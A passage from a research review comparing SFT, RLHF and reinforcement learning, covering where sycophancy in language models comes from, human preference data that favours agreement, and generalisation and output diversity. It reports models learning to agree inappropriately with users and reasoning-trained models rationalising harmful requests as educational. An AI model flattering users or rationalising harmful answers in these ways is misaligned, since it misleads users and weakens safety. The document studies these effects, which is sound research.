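Yang and colleagues tested preference stages that used DPO or a close variant, mostly on answers written and ranked by language models. None used PPO with a reward model trained on live users' votes, where the common view would be most likely to hold. The study is good evidence about current open recipes for small models, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in the original sense.

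The SFT stage may not be independent of preference training either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had been through preference training. SFT could pass on those models' sycophancy, just as it passed on ChatGPT's style in the imitation experiments. The sycophancy would then appear at the SFT stage even though another company's RLHF had caused it. Training on answers written entirely by people would test this, but none of these studies tried it.

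Even a base model may have learned sycophancy from instruction-style data. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B became much more likely to give in to an opposing opinion when its developers added such data late in pretraining. An opposing opinion raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points before the addition, and by 59 points 2,000 training steps later.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in two of the three model families, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. They infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

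This evidence is weak, partly because the direction seems to pick up a friendly, personal tone as well as sycophancy. One of the highest-scoring datasets consists of maths problems, such as one about a Mr. Johnson taking his three children swimming. A dataset's average also doesn't capture the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which DPO learns from. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones.

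All three benchmarks used language models as judges. This matters least for the opinion test, where the judge only has to identify which of two positions an answer takes. Deciding whether advice is too validating is harder, and the judge's preferences could affect the score. The fall in Tülu 3's SycEval score is better supported, because Yao and colleagues found a change in the same direction without using a judge.

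### Agreement in human preference data

The most detailed evidence on people's own preferences comes from Meta. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

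| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a fault. Arena voters also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or personal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. The pressure to agree depends on the claim, who is choosing, and what instructions they have.

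A weak average preference for agreement could still do harm, because RLHF can amplify it, as it can a mild preference for formatting. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If a reward model learned from this to favour agreement whether or not the user was right, RLHF with β = 0.1 could raise the share of agreeable answers from 20% to about 90%. A better reward model might learn to favour agreement only with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these preferences, so they can't say which outcome is more likely.

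The researchers trained a small Llama model with AI feedback, using grading instructions written by another language model to promote values such as supportiveness. One set included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one model to express the value and another to suppress it. The models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values they expected to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. Still, all 20 selected values produced a gap in the expected direction, even though no user had asked for more agreement.

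## Generalisation: how matched training data changes the winner

As with sycophancy, the training data could matter more than the method for generalisation, which is how well a model does on inputs unlike those it trained on. A 2023 comparison found that RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs but gave much less varied answers. A separate dispute concerns reasoning models trained with RLVR. Early studies reported that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT does not, but later ones found that much of the difference disappears when SFT uses comparable data.

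### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the methods on two tasks, using versions of LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, they trained an SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and then ran PPO. They tested the models on more Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the models had been trained to summarise. For instruction following, they took the SFT and PPO models from AlpacaFarm and tested them on three sets of prompts. The first resembled the training data, the second was AlpacaEval, and the third contained requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

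GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. The RLHF models had higher win rates than the SFT models on every test set, whether or not it resembled the training data.

A model that starts ahead can stay ahead without generalising any better, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's win rate fell on unfamiliar inputs. The RLHF and SFT win rates fell by similar amounts on news articles and on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step requests, so the evidence that it generalises better, rather than just performing better overall, comes mostly from one set of machine-written prompts.

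The result for news articles also depends on the judge. As a check on GPT-4, people judged the summaries of 25 articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the SFT summary, but the human judges preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. A sample of 25 articles is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong, but the human judgments don't support RLHF's lead on news.

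As with InstructGPT, the RLHF model was trained using human comparisons that the SFT model did not have. To test the reward model without reinforcement learning, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers from the SFT model for each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. This method did better than RLHF on summaries and worse on instructions. On summaries, selecting answers with the reward model was therefore enough to beat plain SFT, with no further training of the chat model. The reward model also generalised well to a new subject. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, where people agree with each other less.

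### The cost in variety

To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries of the same post and scored how much they differed in wording (the share of distinct word sequences) and in meaning (one minus the average similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning). They also scored the variety across summaries of 500 different posts. RLHF greatly reduced the variety for a single post. They published exact figures for a second family of models, Meta's OPT. These are for its 6.7-billion-parameter version:

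| Summaries compared | Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several of the same post | Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Several of the same post | Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| One of each post | Wording | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One of each post | Meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model gave nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. In the smaller OPT models and in LLaMA, RLHF also made summaries of different posts less varied, though the effect was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues interpret this reduction as a tendency to write in one style whatever the input. They found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures were designed for short texts.

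Whether this loss of diversity matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose an RLHF model solves 60% of problems but gives the same solution each time, while an SFT model has an independent 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With one attempt, the RLHF model's success rate is 20 percentage points higher. With five attempts and a way to recognise a correct solution, the RLHF model still solves 60%, but the SFT model solves 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Kirk and colleagues suggest RLHF for chatbots, whose users often ask unfamiliar things, and SFT for work that needs many different outputs, such as writing stories or searching for a model's weaknesses.

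A stronger KL penalty made the RLHF model's summaries less varied and generally worse. It should have restored some variety, because in the exact solution from which DPO is derived, a very large penalty weight β gives back the SFT model. PPO evidently did not reach that solution, so some of the loss of variety may come from how PPO optimises rather than from its objective.

SFT can also affect variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

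### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up their comparison in the phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which became widely known. Their work and the studies that followed it used RLVR or similar training rather than RLHF. The difference matters because a program that checks answers is as reliable on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones, but a reward model may not be. The dispute over their claim is still useful here because it has produced the most careful attempts to give SFT and reinforcement learning the same data.

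One of Chu and colleagues' tasks was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. When the prompt gave them other values, the SFT model's accuracy collapsed, but a model that had gone through reinforcement learning after SFT did much better.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the SFT failure and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained their SFT models on Sokoban prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them on prompts that renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original move names and none of those with new names.

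When the researchers gave the model the renamed prompts but scored its answers by the old names, it succeeded 93% of the time. This showed that it had ignored the new names rather than lost the ability to solve the puzzle. The model had learned to ignore the wording of the instructions because it never changed during training. Llama 3.1 8B did the same in both games. Qwen was an exception in the card game, scoring 23% to 25% by the new card values and only 1% by the old ones.

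The remedy was to vary the prompts. For Sokoban, the researchers named the moves with four random words in each training example, so the model had to read the instructions. Some of their models also learned from example answers with written-out reasoning. These are Qwen's success rates:

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
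| SFT, moves only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with new names but did not help with harder puzzles, where training on reasoning helped more. The model in the third row was trained only on fixed prompts, yet it did better than reinforcement learning when the moves were renamed as numbers. When they were renamed as arbitrary symbols, it did worse than reinforcement learning, at 22% against 55%. The reinforcement learning run had started from a little SFT on reasoning, so comparing it with SFT on bare moves does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the answers' content.

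However, the reinforcement learning baseline was weak. With Llama, it solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, while every SFT version solved at least 91%. Its Sokoban reward counted only moves that matched an expert's, so it got no credit for equally good alternatives. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3 8B model that they had trained on each game with reinforcement learning. The study is strong evidence that fixed prompts caused much of SFT's apparent failure, but much weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning.

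### One answer per prompt against eight

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed to another imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Studies often give both methods the same prompts, but SFT usually trains on one answer per prompt, while reinforcement learning trains on several attempts.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on about 17,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they collected correct solutions from either the stronger Qwen3 14B or the model they had trained with reinforcement learning. To measure generalisation, they averaged the scores on 12 tests outside mathematics, covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense.

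With one solution per prompt, SFT closely matched reinforcement learning on maths but did worse on the other tests. The researchers then changed the SFT datasets. They first kept only the problems that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning. This cut the data to about 10,000 examples, yet the general scores rose, possibly because imitating solutions to problems far too hard for the model did harm. Next they included as many correct answers to each problem as the model had produced during reinforcement learning, about 39,000 in all. When these answers came from the RL-trained model, SFT scored just below reinforcement learning. Finally they added 98,641 incorrect answers, to match everything the model had produced during reinforcement learning.

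| Training | Answers used | Average on 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a 70:30 mixture of RL-trained and Qwen3 answers | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
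| SFT on a 90:10 mixture of RL-trained and Qwen3 answers | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT therefore caught up only when trained on answers from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so a developer could not have used this recipe without doing the reinforcement learning first. When trained on Qwen3 14B's answers, SFT stayed seven points behind even after all the samples were matched. A cleaner test would use the base model's own correct solutions, which a program can select without reinforcement learning.

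Hou and colleagues also say that SFT on the best mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning, but the lead is only 0.6 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The lead is even less convincing because they tried several mixtures and trained each model only once. On a second base model, Qwen3 8B, SFT on the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

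### Why more answers helped

More answers also mean more training, so the researchers also tried SFT on a smaller set of answers, repeating them until the computation was about the same as with the full set. The general scores were lower than with the full set, so the number of different answers mattered, not only the number of training steps.

Imitating wrong answers did no harm. Two language models rated the reasoning in samples of these answers as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases, so the typical wrong answer was sound until a late mistake. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with extra correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

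Hou and colleagues think the extra answers helped because they covered rare solution methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and eight answers per problem covered 132. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that SFT learns each method roughly in proportion to how often it appears, while reinforcement learning gives equal weight to all methods that lead to a correct answer. In practice, reinforcement learning may weight methods less equally. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models gave nearly the same answer each time they were given the same prompt, though they were trained to maximise a learned reward rather than correctness.

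### Scores worse than guessing

Scores on two of the 12 tests cast doubt on the averages. MMLU-Pro's questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3 14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. The same SFT model scored 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the test.

A model that knew nothing but always picked an option would score much higher than 1.1%, so ignorance alone can't explain the result. The model that got this score also solved 90.5% of school maths problems, so training had not ruined it. Most likely, the test software could not find an answer in most of its responses, because they either ended in an unexpected form or ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. If its readable answers were right as often as the RL-trained model's, a score of 1.1% would mean that the software could read an answer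 to only about one question in 40.

This remains an inference, because Hou and colleagues do not explain these scores or report how many responses the software failed to read. An unfamiliar box can't be the whole problem, because the model trained with reinforcement learning also learned to put its final answer in a box, as maths benchmarks often require, and it scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro. It is also unclear why SFT on that model's own answers, presumably in the same format, reached only 19.4%.

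Leaving out the two tests changes the comparison considerably:

| Training, with one SFT answer per prompt | All 12 tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the 70:30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT on the mixture already matched reinforcement learning before the researchers added any samples. The large gap they set out to explain came mostly from two tests that may have measured whether software could parse the answers.

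The gap's later disappearance is uncertain for the same reason. SFT on the RL-trained model's answers gained five points when the researchers used all the samples. Raising only the two doubtful scores to the RL-trained model's level would have increased the average by 3.7 points. The researchers report scores for each test only for the smaller datasets, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from those two tests. Their evidence about rare methods comes from the same two tests, so it is weaker too.

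Reinforcement learning's gains may come partly from learning to give answers in a usable format. Four tests account for almost 90% of its improvement over the base model: MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and a planning test. On the other eight, it gained less than two points on average. The base model's score of 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard is also suspiciously low, since Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter versions scored around 69%. Learning to give usable answers helps users, but it is not the broad transfer of reasoning from maths to other subjects that the average seems to show.

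A researcher can easily check for this failure by counting the responses from which the software extracts no answer and reading a sample of them. The failure can distort any comparison of training methods, because SFT and reinforcement learning often lead a model to present its answers differently.

### Stopping too early

The amount of training can also decide the result. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoned solutions. After one pass over the data, Qwen3 14B was much better at maths, only slightly better on some other tests, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT does not generalise. After eight passes, performance outside maths had recovered from an early dip, and the model also did better than its base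 version on coding, science and instruction following.

During the dip, the models wrote extremely long answers and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Hou and colleagues went through their SFT data only once, and their smaller datasets were about this size. Their SFT training may therefore have ended during the dip, and overlong answers could have contributed to the very low MMLU-Pro scores.

Ren and colleagues also compared two training runs of the same length, each with 640 updates of 32 examples. One run went through all 20,480 examples once, and the other went through an eighth of them eight times. The table adds their normal training run, which used eight times as many examples per update.

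| Training data | Passes | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Hard science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 examples | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| About 2,500 examples | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 examples | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Repetition worked better than variety here, whereas Hou and colleagues found the reverse. The amount of training may explain the difference. In the first two rows, the model processed about 20,000 examples in total, perhaps too few to learn long solutions without seeing them repeatedly. Hou and colleagues' comparison involved more than 100,000, by which point the model may have had little left to learn from repeated answers. Training can also go on too long. In Ren and colleagues' most aggressive runs, even the maths scores eventually fell.

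The quality of the examples also mattered. Training Qwen3 14B on NuminaMath, a collection with less reliable solutions, lowered its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on the checked solutions raised it to 55.1%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the game involves no science. The researchers suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining much from it.

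As in Kirk and colleagues' study, which model was best depended on the measure. Training Qwen3 14B on only the final explanations, without the reasoning, lowered its scores on maths, coding and science. But it followed instructions better (71.7% against 68.9%), and a reward model rated its answers to open-ended prompts higher. Training on reasoning examples also made the models less safe. Their reasoning would justify answering harmful requests, for instance by concluding that the purpose was educational.

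These experiments show that SFT can generalise beyond the subject of its training data. They compare one kind of SFT with another, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning with the same resources would have done better.

### What to hold equal

Sharma and colleagues used the same model to write the examples and to give the feedback. A researcher who does this still has to decide how much of each resource to give the two methods.

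| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Reinforcement learning makes several attempts at each prompt, while SFT may see one answer |
| Correct answers | Reinforcement learning also learns from its failures |
| All sampled answers | SFT imitates the wrong answers, while reinforcement learning is told which they are |
| Training computation | One method may need far more computation to produce its answers |
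| Labelling cost | The price of an example relative to a judgement varies between tasks |

Matching prompts makes sense if good problems are scarce, but it puts SFT at a disadvantage when more answers would be easy to generate. Matching all the answers removes that disadvantage but creates another, because only reinforcement learning can use wrong answers as examples of what to avoid.

Matching the computation used in training leaves out the computation used to make the data. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts to find a correct answer to each prompt, but Qwen3 14B never solved 1,784 of the 17,391 problems. At 128 attempts each, those problems alone would have taken about 228,000 attempts, more than the roughly 139,000 in the whole reinforcement learning run, and they contributed nothing to the SFT dataset. Using the RL-trained model's answers adds the computation used for reinforcement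 learning. But a developer can reuse a set of answers to train many models, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new ones each time.

Labelling cost matters most for RLHF, where people supply the data, and equal spending can favour either method. If an expert charges $40 to write a program and $10 to compare two, $40,000 buys 1,000 examples for SFT or 4,000 comparisons for RLHF. For Kirk and colleagues' Reddit summaries, the examples were essentially free because people had written them for their own posts, while the comparisons needed paid annotators. With RLVR, one answer key is enough to mark any number of attempts, so matching labelling costs doesn't limit how many answers either method uses.

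The fairest choice therefore depends on what a developer is short of. A study can be useful to developers with different constraints if it reports scores at several dataset sizes, along with the cost of generating and labelling the data. When SFT used the RL-trained model's answers as training data in Hou and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning led it by five points at one dataset size and by 0.1 at another.
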